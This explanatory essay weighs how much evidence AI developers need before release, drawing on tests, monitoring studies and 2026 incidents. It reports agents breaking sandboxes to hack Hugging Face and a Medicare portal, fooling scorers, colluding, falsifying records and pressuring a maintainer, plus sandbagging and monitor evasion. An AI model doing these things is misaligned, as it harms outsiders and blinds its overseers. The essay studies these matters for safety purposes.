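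Part of the answer is to count dangers on both sides. As Sunstein's objection suggests, a precaution might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, for example by giving a reckless competitor the lead. If it raises the overall risk, e is negative and no value of L can justify it. But when the chances that it prevents or causes the catastrophe are both tiny, nobody can tell which is larger, so the calculation isn't trustworthy. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic avoids this problem, though any cutoff for what counts as realistic is somewhat arbitrary. The case for caution about AI doesn't have to rely on such tiny chances if the danger is anywhere near 1%.

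### Large losses from delay

The 0.2% threshold in the example assumes that a precaution does little damage compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) challenges that assumption. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If C is 400 instead of 1, and L and e stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 80%, and once C reaches 500, no amount of evidence can justify the precaution.

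However, few precautions would sacrifice that much, because most would only postpone the benefits. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence ended all death as soon as it arrived, and every life counted equally, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost in expectation only if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, the delay has to avert at least 7.5% of the risk. Whether it could depends on how much people could learn or fix in a year. Counting the improvements in quality of life that Bostrom also considers would increase the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay.

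Deaths during a delay are permanent too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Option value, however, depends on whether a decision removes later choices. A developer that delays can usually still release the model next year, but a developer that publishes the model's weights can't take them back.

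A very long delay is much harder to justify in this way. Perhaps half the people now alive would die during a fifty-year ban, so the ban would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 50 percentage points. That figure leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside how to minimise existential risk, and that a final judgment would have to consider more than he included in his models. Someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent all future generations from existing would put L far higher, and could support a long ban on much weaker evidence.

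## What tests and a record of safe releases can show

A threshold such as 0.2% is useful only if someone can tell whether a model falls above or below it. The most obvious evidence is that AI companies have released many models, and none is known to have caused a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. A standard statistical method gives a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is.

### The rule of three

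Suppose that every release has the same unknown probability r of causing a catastrophe, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of n safe releases in a row is then (1 − r)^n. A record of n safe releases rules out, with 95% confidence, any r that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on r of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to put an upper bound on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered.

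| Safe releases in a row | Upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At one release a month, a company would need 250 years to reach the last row.

After twenty safe releases, 14% is only an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk could be as low as zero. The record is good evidence against a high risk, because if each release had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, twenty safe releases in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. But if the chance were 1% per release, they would happen 82% of the time, so by Bayes' rule, someone unsure whether the risk is 1% or zero should barely change their mind.

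People have billions of conversations with models, but counting conversations instead of releases still doesn't rule out a catastrophe. After a billion conversations without one, the upper bound on the risk is about three in a billion per conversation. If people then have another billion conversations with the next model, that bound allows for about three catastrophes.

### Releases that are not alike

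The rule of three assumes that every release carries the same risk, but each major model is usually more capable than the last. If the risk doubles with each release, the next one carries about as much risk as all the earlier ones combined. Twenty safe releases then provide about as much evidence as one safe trial of the next model, which gives an upper bound of 95% on its risk.

OpenAI could reply that its safeguards improve too. If they improve fast enough to halve the risk with each release, the risk of the next one after the same twenty releases would be below two in a million. The record fits either pattern, so choosing between them requires knowing why the earlier models did no great harm. They may have been well-behaved or too weak to do much damage.

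thezvi thinks several past models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, were plausible examples of sudden change, in which new kinds of use became possible. He expects the most important changes to come later, when safety methods stop working just as failures become much more dangerous. He thinks it quite likely that these two things will happen together, because one is a key cause of the other. The earlier jumps do show that sudden change needn't be disastrous, but they happened in models that couldn't have done very much if they had misbehaved.

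### Continuous progress that is too fast

A new model may differ from the ones already released safely. OpenAI's answer is that progress is continuous, so each model resembles the one before. But continuous progress can still be too fast for safety if models change a lot in the time it takes people to respond.

If capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, the safeguard will be used on a system eight times as capable as the one that prompted it. If capability means the length of task a model can finish, a safeguard designed for a model that could work alone for an hour will have to deal with one that can work alone for eight hours, even though every model in between may have landed exactly on the trend.

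The same arithmetic supports OpenAI's position when problems can be fixed quickly. If a fix takes a month, systems are only about 1.2 times as capable by the time it is ready, so learning from release works well for problems such as a newly discovered way around a filter. It works much less well for problems that require new alignment methods or laws, which can take years.

The doubling time may also shrink. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If research at twice the speed cut the doubling time to two months, the year-long safeguard would have to handle a system 64 times as capable. The effect would probably be smaller, since progress also depends on computing power. The MIRI essay points out that OpenAI's own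 forecast of centuries' worth of change within years seems to rely on AI improving itself rather than on existing trends continuing. If so, past data may be a poor guide even to the next few models.

Smooth progress on one measure can also produce a jump on another. If an attack needs 100 steps and all of them have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the attack in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Somebody tracking single steps would see a good model get slightly better, while the attack went from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Testers can avoid this surprise if they know which measure to track, but they have to think of the attack first.

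### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, or something that a dangerous plan would require. If the model can't, its intentions matter much less.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published a test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR couldn't set an upper bound without more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment on trends in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, as well as on the test.

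Anthropic's biology exercise for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had mixed results, which Mowshowitz quotes from the company's report on the model. Experts spent up to 16 hours on difficult projects with the model's help. One project was on viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

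Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what number would have changed the decision. Without an answer, each new model can score a little higher than the last and still pass. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

When a model fails a test of a dangerous task, this shows that the testers couldn't get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. If they tried hard and the model still fell far short, that is strong evidence that the current model can't do the task. It is weaker evidence that users won't get it to succeed a year later with better tools. Both inferences assume that the model was trying to succeed.

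### Models trained to misbehave

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Nobody knows which real models do this, if any, so researchers train some models to sandbag and check whether their methods can identify those models.

In December 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published the results of a contest of this kind that evaluated ten detection methods. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Some of the models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat methods that used only their answers. Methods that used a model's internal activity were more promising, but the first team found ways to make those give wrong results too.

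Extra training worked better. Training on a single correct example of the task was enough to bring out the full ability of the models that had been hiding it. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less if testers only want to know what a model can do. The method also requires a correct example, which testers may not have for a task nobody has solved.

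Researchers can similarly test audits that look for hidden goals, and they can calculate how good an audit would need to be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. It runs an audit that catches 80% of such models and never flags a sound one, and the audit finds nothing. The chance of a hidden goal falls to about 1%. This is a big improvement, but if a hidden goal would lead to catastrophe, the risk is still about five times the 0.2% threshold.

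For a clean result to lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to below 0.2%, the audit would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models. By the rule of three, the developer would need to build nearly 80 such models and catch every one to be 95% confident that the audit was that good. But the goals that researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in training. If the audit catches only 30% of the accidental ones, a clean result lowers the 5% to 3.6%.

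### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second AI can monitor this text and the model's actions, and block an action before it does harm. This is one of the most useful safeguards developers have, because if a model needs to write down a harmful plan, the monitor can read it.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this kind of oversight might fail. By December the institute had test results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The numbers below are from *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

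One experiment tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the study managed only problems that would take about six. If that ability carries over to other kinds of thinking, a model could work out a fairly complicated plan without writing any of it down for a monitor to read. The study doesn't establish that it does, though, and solving a mathematics problem is different from planning sabotage.

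The researchers also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, not how often they do it unprompted.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

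If a monitor flags nothing, that is therefore decent evidence that a model isn't carrying out a long and complicated plan, but much weaker evidence against harm that takes a few simple steps. Any monitor's count of bad behaviour is also a minimum. UK AISI treats its own counts of cheating in tests as minimums, even after checking its monitor against examples that people had identified by hand.

The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier versions, and that OpenAI found a marked decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. The MIRI essay quotes a 2015 post in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, discussed containment measures such as isolated computers and outside code reviews, and wrote that he wasn't optimistic they would work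 "for anything except accidental errors".

### Models that suspect a test

All of this evidence is harder to interpret if models can detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Signs of it may appear in a model's reasoning or only in its internal activity.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of its December study, describes tests that the institute ran on models before their release. In one, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

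A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or behaving differently. Anthropic tried to measure whether the suspicion affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how the behaviour changed. A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better than usual, behave worse, or mention the test and carry on as normal.

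The rule of three shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test runs. If suspecting a test doesn't affect its behaviour, its rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. But suppose it suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in that situation is about 7%. This is the worst case, but it can't be ruled out without knowing how suspicion affects the model.

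Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during one of UK AISI's tests in July 2026, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real, because it may believe the same thing when its targets are real.

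A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects it is being tested, though a bad result is still worrying. Developers can try to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations. They can also train models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, as Anthropic says it wants Claude to do. It is hard to confirm that this training worked, because that takes another test, which the model may also suspect.

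### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combined most of these kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. One of its central claims is that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models and with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Two of these arguments support only a judgement of "somewhat unlikely".

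Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these probably aren't. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed any misalignment in them, and it would have relied on similar tests to do so. The report acknowledges that models may suspect they are being tested more often than Anthropic thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

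In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

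Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Whether Anthropic met its burden of proof depends on the standard. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was right, which supports its case if a developer has to show only that the risk is probably low. The report fell well short of the stricter standard of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

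METR's reason for agreeing also helps explain the record of safe releases. If models have been safe mainly because they couldn't do much, each new release could make that explanation false, and people need to notice when that happens. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

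In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models were dangerously speeding up AI research. This time METR had extensive access to the company's private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

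## What incidents have revealed before a catastrophe

AI models have caused no known catastrophe, but in the summer of 2026 several of them attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the work the models were doing. OpenAI's case for learning step by step depends on small failures like these giving people enough warning to prevent large ones. A warning is useful in this way only if it meets five conditions:

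1. It comes before the serious harm.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone works out what caused it.
4. The people who can do something about it hear of it.
5. They act.

If any one of these steps fails, the warning is wasted. If each of the last four succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of early signs would lead to action. All the steps must also be finished before the harm occurs.

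### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, though not to its customers' data.

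The first signs had come two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages. But the leaders who handled the later security response didn't know that agents had set up a message board, or why it mattered. When heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted the tests. Agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July.

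Someone noticed the behaviour in late May, about six weeks before that attack. As a warning, the sighting failed the third and fourth conditions, because OpenAI had not understood what the behaviour meant and the right people had not heard about it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

The company was also slow to notice the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat had long been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

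OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had used the investigation to get better at catching these particular behaviours.

### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI let outsiders look into the cause. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

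Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. The scorer did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

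OpenAI calls agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task might have prevented it, and OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help in that situation.

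METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed signs in May is OpenAI's own. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

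OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some of its training and extended its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which is what critics of OpenAI's 2025 statement wanted for AI development in general. OpenAI has adopted it for alerts about work in progress, where a mistaken pause does relatively little harm.

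### The Medicare breach

An earlier breach took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

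Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited another four weeks to email the agency that runs the portal, and used an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

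Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he dated the breach to 18 July. This is probably a mistake for 18 June, which was still the date in America when the breach happened. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) says disclosure took nearly three months, which fits June.

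Australia had missed the breach too, and an inquiry will examine why its security agencies failed to detect it. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice based on the Hugging Face attack. An agent from the same company had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but apparently nobody in Australia knew yet.

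Even so, the government responded to the breach by closing the portal, moving the data to more secure systems and setting up a taskforce. The breach also strengthened its case for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027. The warning eventually met all five conditions, but only because nothing worse happened during the three months it took.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September.

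OpenAI marked two of those four as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after being refused access. Its reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical, but it went ahead. An automated grader then marked some of its responses correct. Bengio has suggested that such rewards also help explain the Hugging Face attack, because a model rewarded for undetected cheating is more likely to cheat again.

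Graders can misbehave as well. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model OpenAI was using as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. In other cases, models hid mistakes or invented missing data.

The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, and not the number of runs that went well. Anthropic has published a more complete count for one kind of incident. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.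 This suggests that such cases are rare, but Anthropic had overlooked one for seven months even though it was actively looking.

In September OpenAI set deadlines for publishing new cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it will disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve outsiders, can take longer. The Medicare breach would presumably have been one of these, so the rule is weakest for the cases that people outside the company most need to know about. The deadlines also don't help OpenAI notice a case, and noticing was the slowest step in the Medicare breach.

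### UK AISI's test of Mythos 5

UK AISI noticed its own incident much faster. Between 25 and 28 July, it gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

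In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But the institute says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

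A security alert on 28 July led staff to the problem, and they stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because the test itself was not being monitored. UK AISI published its findings on 4 August, after telling GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. UK AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and started building monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

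| Incident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | Told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July, with signs from 12 May | 19 July | By 21 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| UK AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Before 4 August | 4 August |

UK AISI had some warning of its own. On 21 July, it reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack the same day. Four days is very little time to redesign a test, but the institute also says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

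### Did the warnings come in time?

Supporters of learning step by step can point to these events, in which the harm was small and developers learned about failures they hadn't foreseen and changed how they work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar argument based on an earlier model. Anthropic reviewed that model's alignment for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute concludes that testing beforehand is still necessary, but control should centre on staged deployment with live monitoring.

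This supports learning from use, but not necessarily from public release. The incidents in the table all happened while companies or officials were testing or training models, some of which were never meant for the public. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could be over 100 times lower with ChatGPT's normal set-up than in the test. The released product may have been safer, so a rule requiring proof of safety only at release would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face attack.

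Critics can use the same events to argue that developers failed to stop a danger. OpenAI had seen signs in May and had suitable monitors that it wasn't using. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also change some things internally.

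An angrier essay, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, counts at least three "warning shots" from OpenAI. The first was GPT-4o, which flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw an update. The essay describes the failures as completely distinct, which is a reason to worry about the third condition, because a developer can understand each failure well enough to fix it without knowing what will cause the next one.

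A more relaxed interpretation is that the agents were merely too persistent. They were trying to finish their tasks, and UK AISI says Mythos 5 was too. Some of its runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look unsolvable within the rules. An agent that attacks a company to pass a test isn't pursuing a plan to take over the world, and better instructions might solve much of the problem. Several agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

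That is probably right about the motive, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. thezvi, writing about models that get around restrictions to complete a task, calls this "the most classic alignment failure of all". The agents also did more than persist. METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, and did extensive research into falsifying their own records. At UK AISI, some runs of Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though the model had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. Agents in ordinary use will also meet impossible tasks, and AISI (2026) points out that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

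The evidence that a warning came "in time" depends on which danger it was about. The signs in May did not prevent the attack in July. The attack did lead OpenAI to take precautions against something worse, though nobody yet knows whether they are good enough. Confirming that a warning came early enough requires knowing when the serious harm would otherwise have happened.

### Dangers that may give no warning

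The agents in these incidents were easy to notice because they caused an outage, sent tens of thousands of messages and set off security alerts. A list of known incidents would not include a model that hid its behaviour successfully.

The record of incidents is biased towards clumsy misbehaviour because it is easier to catch. If careful and clumsy misbehaviour were equally common, and monitors caught 90% of the clumsy kind and 10% of the careful kind, a developer would see nine clumsy cases for every careful one and might conclude that its models are bad at hiding misbehaviour. If it improved its monitors using only the cases it had caught, the imbalance could get worse.

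There are early signs of concealment. METR's investigators found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit or hide their reasoning. A model that writes its reasoning down can still mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the invalid justifications Mythos 5 gave for its attacks could make monitoring harder, because a monitor may accept the same excuses the model did. These are warnings, but they come from attempts that somebody caught, so they can't show how many others went undetected.

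Large-scale misuse by a person could also come without a smaller version first. Someone planning a single devastating attack has good reason to avoid trial runs that might attract attention. If they use a model whose weights anyone can download, no developer can notice their preparations. The 2026 incidents give some warning because they show what models can do, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. But a warning about hacking is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so people have to rely on capability tests for that.

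The third possibility is that progress becomes too fast for people to act in time after noticing a problem. In the Medicare breach, 83 days passed between the agent's action and OpenAI's email. That delay was acceptable for a leak of health statistics, but a developer could now replace the model with a considerably stronger one in that time.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so people can leave the building without embarrassment. He predicted that nothing would do this for artificial general intelligence. Experts would keep disagreeing about how near it was, and there would be no moment when worrying became clearly respectable.

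The events of 2026 count against part of this. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reported that by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for AI development to slow down. Leaders of major AI companies also asked the United Nations to regulate the technology. It is hard to call a worry embarrassing when the leaders of these companies express it publicly. The incidents were not the only reason they did so, since rapid progress also alarmed many people in the industry.

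However, an alarm also has an agreed meaning, and people know what to do when it rings. Some people took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that AI may soon escape human control, while others took it as a sign that a company had neglected its network security. Both could be true, but nobody had agreed in advance what either conclusion would require a developer to do. Yudkowsky was also writing about how close general AI was, and an attack by today's agents does little to settle that question.

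### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks people can't agree on safety standards partly because so little of the evidence is public. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the growing interest in having outsiders verify AI companies' safety claims is premature, since most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. No company has even made public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

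She therefore wants companies and independent investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, and to publish as much of it as possible. This is partly because competing companies find it hard to share details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from what they publish. She also expects publication to bring in scientists who are exposed to the danger but have much less to gain from moving fast. And it would let people judge the investigators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

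Whichever side bears the burden of proof, outsiders need evidence that the companies hold, either to prove danger or to judge whether the companies have proved safety. OpenAI seems to agree, at least in principle. When it announced its reporting rules in September, it wrote that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". An analyst quoted by ABC News called the new process a step in the right direction but noted that it remains "internal and voluntary".

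METR's report shows the limits of voluntary access. The investigators gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, and they had to paraphrase others. They also admit that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation faces this pressure. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

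Outsiders have uncovered an incident without OpenAI's invitation at least once. In September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted the next day that it had never publicly disclosed the episode and promised reporting rules, which it published later that month. The researchers were able to reconstruct the deleted posts because the wiki kept a public edit history. Most of the other incidents began in OpenAI's internal systems, which have no such public history.

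## What OpenAI did when the evidence was incomplete

OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its models, so it usually decides alone how to act on it. It made several such decisions between April 2025 and November 2026, some of which it had committed to beforehand by setting triggers.

### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a finding, specified in advance, that requires a developer to add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might promise that if a model can break into a well-defended network by itself, the company won't release it until hired hackers have tried and failed to make it do so. The UK government's guidance on AI safety describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific precautions at each one, and being prepared to pause if those precautions aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies'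 policies, all of which include conditions for halting development.

Triggers are a compromise between learning from releases and showing that models are safe before releasing them. The developer can release models and learn from them until a model reaches the trigger, at which point the developer bears the burden of proving that model safe before release.

This kind of "if-then" plan can suit people with very different forecasts. Suppose the safeguards would cost 100 units, and an optimist thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will need them in the next two years. For the optimist, agreeing to the rule costs 5 units on average, compared with 100 for building the safeguards today. A pessimist who puts the chance at 80% gets a promise that the developer will probably have to keep.

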